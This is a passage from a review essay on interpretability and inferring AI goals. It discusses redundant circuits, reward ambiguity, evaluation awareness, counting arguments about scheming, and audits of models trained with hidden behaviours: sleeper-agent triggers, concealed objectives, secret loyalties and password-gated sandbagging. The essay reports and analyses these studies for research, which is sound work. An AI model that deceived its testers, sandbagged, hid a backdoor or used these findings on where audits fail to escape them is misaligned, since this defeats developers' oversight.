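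The median pair of circuits also shared only 4% of their connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that overlap is not a reliable guide to whether two circuits work equally well, so Mahale compared the circuits' answers too. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of the sentences, compared with about 59.7% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. He takes this as evidence against a view he attributes to Bayat Makou and colleagues, that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation.

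Many of the circuits performed badly, which weakens that conclusion. About a third had only ten connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, hardly better than guessing between the two names. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits that all reproduced their network's behaviour, whereas many of Mahale's explain very little of it. A stricter standard of accuracy would exclude many of them but might not remove the disagreement, since statements still differed in 43% to 57% of cases among circuits with 500 to 2,000 connections. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all agreed, but so did random sets of that size, because sets that large include practically every part of the model.

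The study also covers only one small model and one task, and more than half of the circuits came from one of the four measures of success. A replication on a second model was planned but had not been run. The result is best read as a warning about current methods of finding circuits. It leaves open whether a large model has several equally good explanations.

### Groups of neurons that can replace one another

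Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, checked alternatives exhaustively in real language models by limiting the search to 12 neurons at a time. The study starts from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. A large model correctly answered a riddle whose solution is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When the researchers removed 18 selected neurons, it answered "Simba", the hero. Removing 18 random neurons had hardly any effect. This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether others could do the same.

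Yavuz wrote 20 questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question that a model answered correctly and with sufficient confidence, he selected 12 influential neurons. For each of the 4,096 subsets of these neurons, he replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and checked whether the model now preferred the simpler question's answer, "Simba".

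| Model | Questions | Answer changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that changed it | Questions with two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never changed an answer. In the last column, "separate" means that two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer on their own. This happened for 17 of the 28 questions whose answer the full group could change. For those 17, it would be misleading to say "these 12 neurons produce the answer", because either subset is enough to change it.

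Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. At a margin of 4, the model gives the right answer about 55 times the probability of the wrong one. Below this margin, 13 of 15 questions had separate subsets, compared with 4 of 13 at or above it. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the questions with high margins may differ in other ways, so the test needs to be repeated with new questions.

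Simple arithmetic could explain the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons change the answer, so two separate groups of five can each change it. If the margin is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. The neurons work in the same way in both cases. In Yavuz's experiments, adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well. Two separate subsets may therefore be portions of one mechanism, each large enough to change a close decision, rather than two mechanisms as in our XOR network.

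An earlier experiment in the same study shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual tests without storing the information it seems to store. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a smaller model that was choosing between two answers for a country's capital. Setting them to zero lowered the margin between the answers by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries made almost no difference, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they stored anything about particular capitals, such as Paris or Stockholm.

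The same control gave a mixed result for the two-step questions. Activations from an unrelated question lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, depending on the model, which is not enough to change the answer because that takes a drop of more than 100%. Activations from the matching simpler question lowered it by 152% to 189%. A large part of the effect therefore came from disturbing the neurons, whatever the new values were.

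Yavuz tested small models on few questions and searched only among neurons he had already selected, so there may be alternatives elsewhere. He also cites work on larger structures by Chen and colleagues, who found several different sparse and faithful circuits for the same task in large language models. In one of these circuits, no single connection was indispensable.

### Does it matter if there are several explanations?

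One reply to these results is that different explanations may not compete, because they may describe a network at different levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use three levels introduced by the neuroscientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. "The network checks whether the inputs differ", "it checks for at least one, but not both" and a list of the weights are compatible because they describe the goal, algorithm and implementation respectively. The reply also reconciles the four interpretations that differed only in what we call true. But the two XOR algorithms are both on Marr's middle level, and they give incompatible accounts of which intermediate results produce the answer. Early and late layers are also competing answers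 to the same question.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the more pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to let us predict and control a network. Engineers often use several models of the same bridge. Either XOR algorithm is good enough if we only want to predict the hand-made network's answers to the four inputs.

Control is harder. Suppose we want the network to answer 0 for the input (1, 0). According to one explanation, silencing "first only" should do it, and according to the other, activating "both" should. Each change alone moves the output only from 1 to ½, while the two together move it to 0. Now suppose XOR is a dangerous ability and a developer tries to remove it by fixing "first only" and "second only" at their averages. The other two neurons still give the right answer for every input, even though the developer's explanation was correct for one circuit and had passed every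 test within it. So the pragmatic reply is reasonable if the developer also tests the explanation on the whole network, using the kind of change they intend to make.

Others still seek a single explanation but set a stricter standard for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. By the second standard, both XOR algorithms are incomplete, since each leaves two of the four neurons unexplained. An explanation covering all four would be that the network computes XOR in two ways and averages the results.

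This agrees with the view that redundancy can be a property of a network rather than a failure of method. The hand-made network has one best explanation, and the ambiguity arose because we asked for the smallest circuit that works. Language models also seem to have some redundancy. Yavuz mentions earlier findings that other parts of a model can take over when researchers disable the parts that normally carry out a task.

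This explanation, however, has as many parts as the network has neurons. Researchers look for small circuits because nobody can understand a list of everything that happens in a large model, but to simplify, they must decide what to leave out. The sparse autoencoders discussed earlier require a similar decision, and their features changed with the random seed. The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and Mahale's protocol would require companies to report how many defensible analyses support a claim. Such standards would at least make these decisions visible.

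How much the ambiguity matters for safety depends on the claim. One working circuit is enough to show that a network can do something, but to show that it has no other way of doing it, an auditor has to rule out every alternative. The number of subsets of neurons to consider doubles with each added neuron, from 4,096 for twelve neurons to about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

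## Arguments from behaviour to an AI system's goals

The company that trained an AI system already has every parameter in a file, so it doesn't need to recover them from behaviour. But it doesn't know what the system will do on untried inputs, or why, and it can't readily find out from the file. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote a warning from Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, that checking the parameters can't show whether a network has learned what its designer intended, because a parameter in such a model has no unique role.

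Knowing a system's goal would make its behaviour in new situations much easier to predict. If we knew that the player in the coin game was trying to reach the coin, we could predict where it would go when the coin moved, without examining its weights. Many arguments about AI safety are therefore about goals and whether we can infer them from a system's behaviour.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

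Formal work on this problem usually represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns points to everything that can happen. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, and training strengthens those that earn more points. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the agent's behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that several reward functions often fit the behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data.

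Two rooms are enough to show this. Every minute, a robot either stays where it is or moves between a hall and a kitchen. A point earned one minute later is worth only 0.9 as much to it, so its discount factor γ is 0.9. Here are two possible rewards:

| What the robot does | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Moves from the hall to the kitchen | 1 | 10 |
| Stays in the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
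| Moves from the kitchen to the hall | 0 | −10 |

The first reward gives the robot points for being in the kitchen, and the second gives it points for arriving there and deducts points for leaving. Suppose the robot starts in the hall. Going to the kitchen and staying there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points under the first reward, and 10 points at once under the second. Moving back and forth forever earns about 5.3 points under either. If the robot starts in the kitchen, every plan earns 10 points less under the second reward, so the best plan is the same under both.

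The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping, which follows the formula

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state before the action a, s′ is the state after it, and Φ assigns each state any number we like. In the example, Φ is 0 for the hall and 10 for the kitchen. The formula adds an amount when the robot arrives in a room and subtracts it again one step later, so only the starting state affects the total.

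Some ambiguity of this kind is acceptable. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity tolerable for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, so we can predict the robot's best moves without knowing which of the two rewards it has.

Other ambiguities are more dangerous. Suppose there is also a cellar, and its door was locked whenever anybody watched the robot. The robot would have behaved the same way whether the reward for entering the cellar was −1,000 or 1,000, but these rewards would lead to opposite behaviour if somebody left the door open. An action with a random outcome creates a similar ambiguity. If a button sends the robot to either room with equal probability, its choice to press the button depends only on the average of the two rooms' rewards, until somebody changes how the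 button works.

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. Suppose the robot chooses each move with a probability proportional to e raised to the move's value. Going to the kitchen, or staying there, is worth one point more than the alternative, so the robot does it 73% of the time. Doubling the reward would raise this to 88%. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002, which shows that potential shaping is the only ambiguity left for agents of this kind, provided the observer knows how the environment responds to actions and how the agent discounts the future. The observer also has to know how noisy the agent's choices are, because a robot with twice the reward and half the sensitivity to reward would also choose the kitchen 73% of the time.

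For language models, researchers often start from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and look for a reward that scores the preferred answer higher. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes the same difficulty in this setting, since many rewards explain the same preferences. If every preferred answer in the data was both more accurate and more polite than its rival, a reward for accuracy and a reward for politeness would both fit perfectly. A polite but wrong answer would distinguish them, because only the politeness reward would score it highly. The paper therefore concentrates on pairs on which a model is uncertain or wrong.

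*IR$^3$* (2026) takes a more modest approach that doesn't need to recover the exact reward used in training. Given a model trained on human preferences, it trains a separate network to pick out that model's response from among several responses produced by the same model before that training. This network's scores estimate what the training rewarded, and an analyst can search the estimate for signs that the model has learned to exploit flaws in the reward. But even the exact reward wouldn't establish the model's goal. In the coin game, the experimenters had written the reward themselves, and the player still went to the wall.

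We can also ask what the agent might do without determining its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the world models that fit an agent's past behaviour, and which actions they leave possible when the environment changes. A world model here covers both what the agent values and how it takes the world to work. If the robot finds the cellar open, we could say only that it might or might not go in. For many other changes, such as new furniture in the hall, all the world models could predict the same move, and we could then predict what the robot will do without knowing its goal.

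### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

People make systematic mistakes, but so far the observer has assumed that the agent pursues its reward competently, apart from random mistakes. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may overestimate the chance of winning, or may understand the odds and enjoy the suspense. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies what an observer can infer about a person's reward without assuming anything about their rationality.

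They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof is one line long, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless. A robot that goes to the kitchen and stays there could be

- a competent planner with a reward for being in the kitchen
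- a perfectly incompetent planner, which always chooses the worst plan, with a penalty for being in the kitchen
- a planner that goes to the kitchen whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything.

More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The competent and incompetent planners would behave identically in every other building too.

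Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, scientists' usual rule of preferring the simplest explanation, can't single out a person's real reward from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Any such program can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as one whose planner ignores the reward. The programs for degenerate pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so a person's real reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

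Pairs that are "about equally" simple can still differ considerably in probability. Under the usual simplicity rule, each additional bit of program halves the probability, so a difference of ten bits is a factor of about a thousand. But the sensible pair is not guaranteed to be the more probable one. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct answer is the shortest program.

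Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that a sensible description of a human being is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main argument is that such a description has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which decisions are irrational, so knowing the policy isn't enough to identify the mistakes.

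Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others make mistakes.

The theorem is about human preferences, and its significance changes when the agent is an AI system. An assistant serving a person needs to know whether the person wants the kitchen or is trying to avoid it. A safety tester who knew an AI system's whole policy could already predict everything it would do, and all three descriptions of the robot would be equally good. The difference would matter if somebody improved the planner, because a more competent robot that wanted the kitchen would still go there, while one that was trying to avoid it would leave. But no tester knows the whole policy. A tester who has seen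 only part of it can use a goal to guess the rest, and different goals lead to different guesses.

### Arvan's argument that tests can never confirm alignment

An AI system is aligned, in the sense that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use, if it is trying to do what a human wants it to do. The philosopher Marcus Arvan, in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), claims to have proved that nobody can reliably establish this about a language model. His argument, as he set it out in Scientific American, goes as follows:

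1. People can give a language model any number of different prompts and put it in any number of different situations, so there is no limit to the functions it may have learned.
2. Researchers can observe it in only a few of those situations. Nobody has tested how a language model behaves when it really has power over humanity, because none has had it.
3. For any good function that fits the observations, there are others that fit equally well and turn out badly later. Arvan's example is "tell humans the truth", compared with telling the truth until the model gains power at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lying from then on.
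4. Therefore neither tests nor studies of the model's workings can show that it has learned the good function.

That date has passed, but any later date would work too, so infinitely many bad functions fit. Arvan concludes that we can make AI systems behave acceptably only in the way we do with people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour.

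One reply is that the same four steps would show that nobody can rely on gravity. Everything we have observed fits the theory that gravity will stop in 2027, or in any later year. Philosophers have long known that finite evidence never logically excludes such theories, yet physicists and engineers still make reliable predictions. Anyone who replies this way rejects the inference from "both functions fit the data" to "the data support both equally". The argument would also undermine Arvan's own remedy, because a system that has always responded to deterrence might have learned to respond to it only until 2027.

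The reply is that an AI system, unlike gravity, could have a reason to behave differently when it is tested. Arvan says that language models know when somebody is testing them and give answers that they expect to satisfy the tester. If a model had a bad goal, hiding it until it was safe to act would be a good strategy, and this would explain a change of behaviour at the critical moment.

This is a different and much better argument. It depends on whether a particular system has a bad goal, can recognise tests and can conceal what it would otherwise do, rather than on the infinite number of functions that fit the data. Researchers can gather evidence about each of these three conditions.

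The developer also has the network's parameters, whereas physicists have no equivalent record for gravity. Always telling the truth and telling it only until 2027 are different functions, so they can't have the same parameters, and the parameters therefore determine which one the network computes. A network with fixed parameters can react to a date or to its own power only if something in its input indicates them, so a tester can tell it that the year is 2030. The problem is still hard, because a model may detect the pretence and, as the work on circuits showed, researchers can't yet reliably find such a condition in a large network. But these are limits of present methods, and Arvan claimed that no method could work.

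Engineers have faced a smaller version of this problem, since nobody could test a processor's division circuit on every pair of numbers in a lifetime. After a faulty circuit cost Intel $475 million in 1994, the company turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification. This method needs an exact specification, which exists for division but which nobody has written for an aligned chatbot.

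Santos-Grueiro makes the rejoinder about testing precise. He calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts, even if the system doesn't recognise the test as a test. His theorem adds such a signal to the earlier problem of two hypotheses that agree on every test and disagree elsewhere. It assumes that such a pair exists, which is most of the conclusion, and he says he doesn't intend a universal impossibility result. The useful part is his explanation that more tests of the same kind may not help because, unlike in ordinary statistics, the data may depend on who is collecting them.

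He illustrates this with a grid that an agent must cross without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in real use. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another steers by the guardrails and gets lost without them. The third wants to save steps, so it keeps to the safe path where it sees many guardrails and takes a risky shortcut where it sees few. All three can pass every test. The two bad agents need different remedies, so it matters why an agent fails. Training on more varied layouts should help the agent that gets lost, but it might only teach the shortcut-taking agent to look for a better sign that it is being watched.

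Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and real use, which depends on how well the system can tell them apart. Suppose tests and real use are equally common and the system can guess which one it is in with at most 60% accuracy. The probability of any given action can then differ by at most about 20 percentage points between the two. If the system had no information about which one it was in, it would have to behave the same on average in both. This gives developers a good reason to make tests resemble real use. But a difference of one in a thousand may be too much if the action is disastrous. Developers also can't safely stage every situation that matters, and the ones they leave out may be the easiest for a system to recognise as real.

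Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, draw a less gloomy conclusion from another impossibility result. They show that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard, no efficient method can in general calculate or even approximate how many mistakes a model can make when it responds to forbidden requests. Attackers face the same obstacle when they try to break the model's safeguards in a predictable way, while ordinary users still benefit whenever developers test the model and repair the faults they find. The result concerns the worst case in a simplified setting, so a particular model may be much more predictable. Their practical advice to test and repair models holds either way, because testing can find faults and make them rarer even if it never proves that none are left.

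### Does the number of bad goals matter?

Arvan draws a stronger conclusion from the infinite number of bad functions, that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, but this doesn't follow. Suppose we are 99% confident that a model will always tell the truth. We can still give a probability of 0.5% to its starting to lie in 2027, 0.25% to its starting in 2028, 0.125% to its starting in 2029, and so on forever. There are infinitely many alternatives, but their total probability is 1%. To get from a number of possibilities to a probability, we need to know how probable each one is.

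The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a more careful counting argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A scheming model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. A model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training for the intended reason, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour during training would serve nearly all of them. So there seem to be many more ways for training to produce a schemer than a model with the intended goal. Carlsmith doubted that every goal deserves equal weight, and argued more loosely that if there are many ways to end up with a schemer and we don't know which kind of model training favours, we should take the possibility seriously. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that are capable of it and trained by standard methods.

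In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Among the functions that fit a set of training data, those that fail on new examples vastly outnumber those that succeed, but trained networks usually succeed. Belrose and Pope reject the premise that we may treat possibilities as equally likely when we know of no reason to prefer one. They also reject the picture of a network as a general planner with a slot that training could fill with any goal.

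Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces the mistake to an argument popular with creationists, who calculate that a protein has practically no chance of coming together at random and conclude that evolution is impossible. But evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% the same. Gyges finds the same reasoning in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have stressed the enormous size of the space of possible minds and the "unbounded degrees of freedom" in the goals a mind could have. Gyges responds that developers start from existing systems, train on data that people produced, and can read the internal state of what they build, rather than drawing a mind at random from that space.

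MIRI's defenders may answer that the size of the space was only meant to show that a dangerous AI is possible. Gyges regards this as a retreat from what Yudkowsky and others have said, for instance that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however we train it. But Gyges doesn't claim that AI is safe, and accepts that incautious developers could still cause a disaster, particularly if they misjudged how large a step they had taken or how well they understood their existing systems. The pessimists doubt that developers understand those systems well, and the evidence on circuits and features gives that doubt some support.

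Another reply to Belrose and Pope is that they should have counted parameter settings instead of functions, because training searches through settings. For the single neuron discussed earlier, only two functions fitted the data, but 12 of the 13 settings produced the same one. Counting settings is consistent with the fact that networks learn, because functions that generalise well may take up most of the parameter space. It does not settle whether the intended goal also takes up more space than its rivals.

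The probability of a good goal depends heavily on how the candidate goals are weighted, even when their number is fixed. Suppose one good goal and 999 bad ones fit the training data. With equal weights, the probability of the good goal is 0.1%. Now suppose each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its weight. If the good goal takes 20 fewer bits than each bad one, its probability is 99.9%. If it takes 20 more, its probability is about one in a billion.

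Nobody has measured such weights for the goals of a large model. The experiments that found a strong bias towards simple functions tested networks on images like those in the training set. The player whose goal is the coin and the player that heads right would both pass such a test. Belrose and Pope have a good case that we learn little from counting alone, but the success of deep learning on familiar inputs doesn't show that training favours the goals we want.

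Some people who worry about AI don't rely on counting arguments. They say that nobody yet knows how to choose training data that reliably produce the intended goals, and that developers must show they have ruled out other goals, as they would have to rule out attacks in computer security. This argument requires an account of how training data affect a network, but it doesn't imply that alignment is impossible or even improbable.

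### From training data to internal structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call for such an account. They note that the main alignment methods all work by changing the data that a model learns from. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, or have people compare its answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. The data influence the algorithms and representations that form inside the network, and these determine how it behaves in new situations. Developers control the data and care about the resulting behaviour, but they don't understand the steps in between.

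In their view, the problem remains even with perfect data, such as thousands of pages of specifications that together pick out a single ideal way of behaving, so that only an aligned model reaches the lowest possible loss. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a cruder rule that satisfies nearly all the examples may need far fewer effective parameters. The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in singular learning theory suggests that training could reach the cruder rule first, and perhaps stay there. Compressing the model later, for example to run on a phone, would make this worse because compression gives up accuracy for simplicity.

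As evidence that real training can behave this way, they cite an experiment by Carroll and others in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution and only later moved to a more complex one with a lower loss. However, the simple solution was a general method and the complex one relied on memorising the training tasks, so a preference for simplicity was an advantage there. The experiment supports the claim that training can pass through a simple solution on the way to an accurate one, but not that the simple one tends to be misaligned.

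Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about patterns that the data actually contain. Acquiring resources is useful for almost any purpose, so a model may learn to do it without anybody intending this. A very capable model may also learn that human decisions are comparatively poor, and work around them without openly disobeying. Safety training may have shallow effects by comparison, since other researchers have found that a little further training undoes them. Reinforcement learning complicates matters further, because the model's own actions influence the data it learns from.

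One of the two objections they discuss is that trial and error has worked so far and will go on working. They answer with the history of the steam engine, which engineers built without much theory until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety required a deeper understanding of heat. They reject the premise that methods which work under present conditions will also work for much more powerful systems. The analogy shows only that this premise can be false.

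The other objection is that networks are too complicated to understand in this way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that as much understanding as safety requires may be out of reach. They are encouraged by the meaningful features found with sparse autoencoders and by the hypothesis that large models converge on shared representations. Both have looked less solid since then, because the features change with the random seed and much of the measured convergence disappeared after a statistical correction.

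They agree with Arvan that tests alone can't assure safety, but they don't accept that internal evidence must fail too. They also don't treat all the goals that fit the data as equally likely, since they aim to find out which ones training is more likely to produce. Such a science could begin with predictions that anyone can check, without having to recover a unique goal or explanation. For example, researchers could use the training levels alone to predict that the player in the coin game will head for the wall, and then move the coin to test the prediction.

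## Evidence from models with hidden behaviour

If an auditor examines an ordinary language model and finds no hidden goal, nobody can check whether the auditor is right. Some researchers therefore train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask other people or AI systems to find it. They can give some auditors only the model's outputs and let others see its activations or train it, then measure how much each kind of access helps.

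### Sleeper agents and the first auditing games

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to pursue a harmful aim. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the harmful behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they seemed safe in tests but would still misbehave when the trigger appeared.

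The experimenters knew the trigger, which a real auditor would not. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. This shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but one model and four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

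### Secrets in outputs and activations

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another followed coded instructions in its prompt, such as replying in Polish, without revealing them. A third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claimed not to know the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from a single exchange.

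In some trials the auditor also received information from inside the model, such as sparse autoencoder features or tokens decoded from a middle layer's activations. In ordinary conversations, this information improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same kind of information taken from the models before the secrets were planted generally didn't help, so the improvement came from the planted secrets.

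When the prompts asked about the secret directly, the most successful methods needed only the model's outputs. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. The auditor then found the coded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Internal information helped less, because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret.

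This limitation applies to internal evidence in general. Activations, like outputs, are responses to particular inputs, so recording them doesn't remove the problem of untried inputs.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the internal methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The model had trained on only 300 conversations, all related to the word, which biased its activations towards it. After the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, hardly any method could find the word through direct questions.

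Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied this bias in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model on 10,000 random texts before and after finetuning, and calculated the average difference in its activations at the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the activations as the model generated text, it wrote about the subject of its finetuning. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista, a model with a planted preference for cats answered with "a cozy cat coffee".

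An AI agent with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But the method requires a copy of the model from before the training, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the bias. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that models with a narrowly planted behaviour may be unrealistic substitutes for models that developers train more broadly.

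### Fifty-six models and one investigator

AuditBench varies the training systematically. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which produced 56 models.

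The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten was right. These are some of the average results:

| What the investigator could use | Evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Outputs | 35.5% |
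| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Chat and many replies whose first words a helper model had written | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Chat and activations shifted towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the models' outputs, but of unusual kinds. A model that has learned not to disclose its hidden behaviour as an assistant may still reveal its training when it writes the user's next message or continues a piece of text. The honesty tool made results worse because it led models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

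Whether internal access helped depended on how the researchers trained the model. For models trained on documents, with the weaker method of training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations with the same method, the average was about 34% with or without internal tools. With the stronger method, internal tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. In the hardest group, the average over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

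Some of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoder features, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that describes activations in words. With either of two tools that used only outputs, the investigator found it in 15 runs, so better questions would have been enough to reveal it.

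No internal tool helped with the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had these models write the user's messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked for Anthropic. This revealed the hidden behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

The low rates were partly due to the investigator. One group of models had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. The autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have used this clue better, so the low rates don't show that the activations lacked the necessary information.

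The rates are also generous because an auditor can succeed with one correct guess out of ten, which doesn't establish what is wrong with the model. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

### False alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by underperforming on a test. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that those two still had the ability. A separate team had to find out which models were sandbagging.

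In 160 hours, with access to outputs and activations, the team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Coin tosses would classify 2.5 models correctly on average, and two or fewer half the time, so we can't conclude that the team did worse than chance.

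Probes designed to detect deception from activations correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests. But they also falsely flagged harmless models with unusual habits, and the team couldn't tell which warnings to trust. Internal access therefore provided evidence that outputs did not, but that evidence wasn't reliable enough for the team to reach a correct verdict.

Training worked better: after a single correct demonstration of the test task, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. How a model responds to training is a third kind of evidence, in addition to outputs and activations, because models that give the same answers may respond differently. However, the demonstration sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do.

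*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to other behaviours. It uses how quickly a model learns a behaviour as evidence of whether the model already had that behaviour. The method's reliability depends heavily on what fraction of the parameters the auditor trains.

Auditors may also need to know what they are looking for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a planted loyalty to a particular party. Five standard ways of questioning them never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition that activated it, unless they also knew whom the models served. Auditors who knew this also got false alarms. In automated conversations, the smallest trained model acted loyally in 40% of transcripts, but the same model without the planted loyalty seemed to do so in 70%. The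 audits used only the models' outputs, so the results don't show whether access to the models' internals would have worked better.

We can't apply these success rates directly to models in use. Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training, because narrow training leaves the traces that Minder and colleagues found, or it may be harder, because the experimenters trained the models to hide it. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might adapt to the auditors and resist them better. In AuditBench, the average success rate for the same 14 behaviours ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the models were trained.

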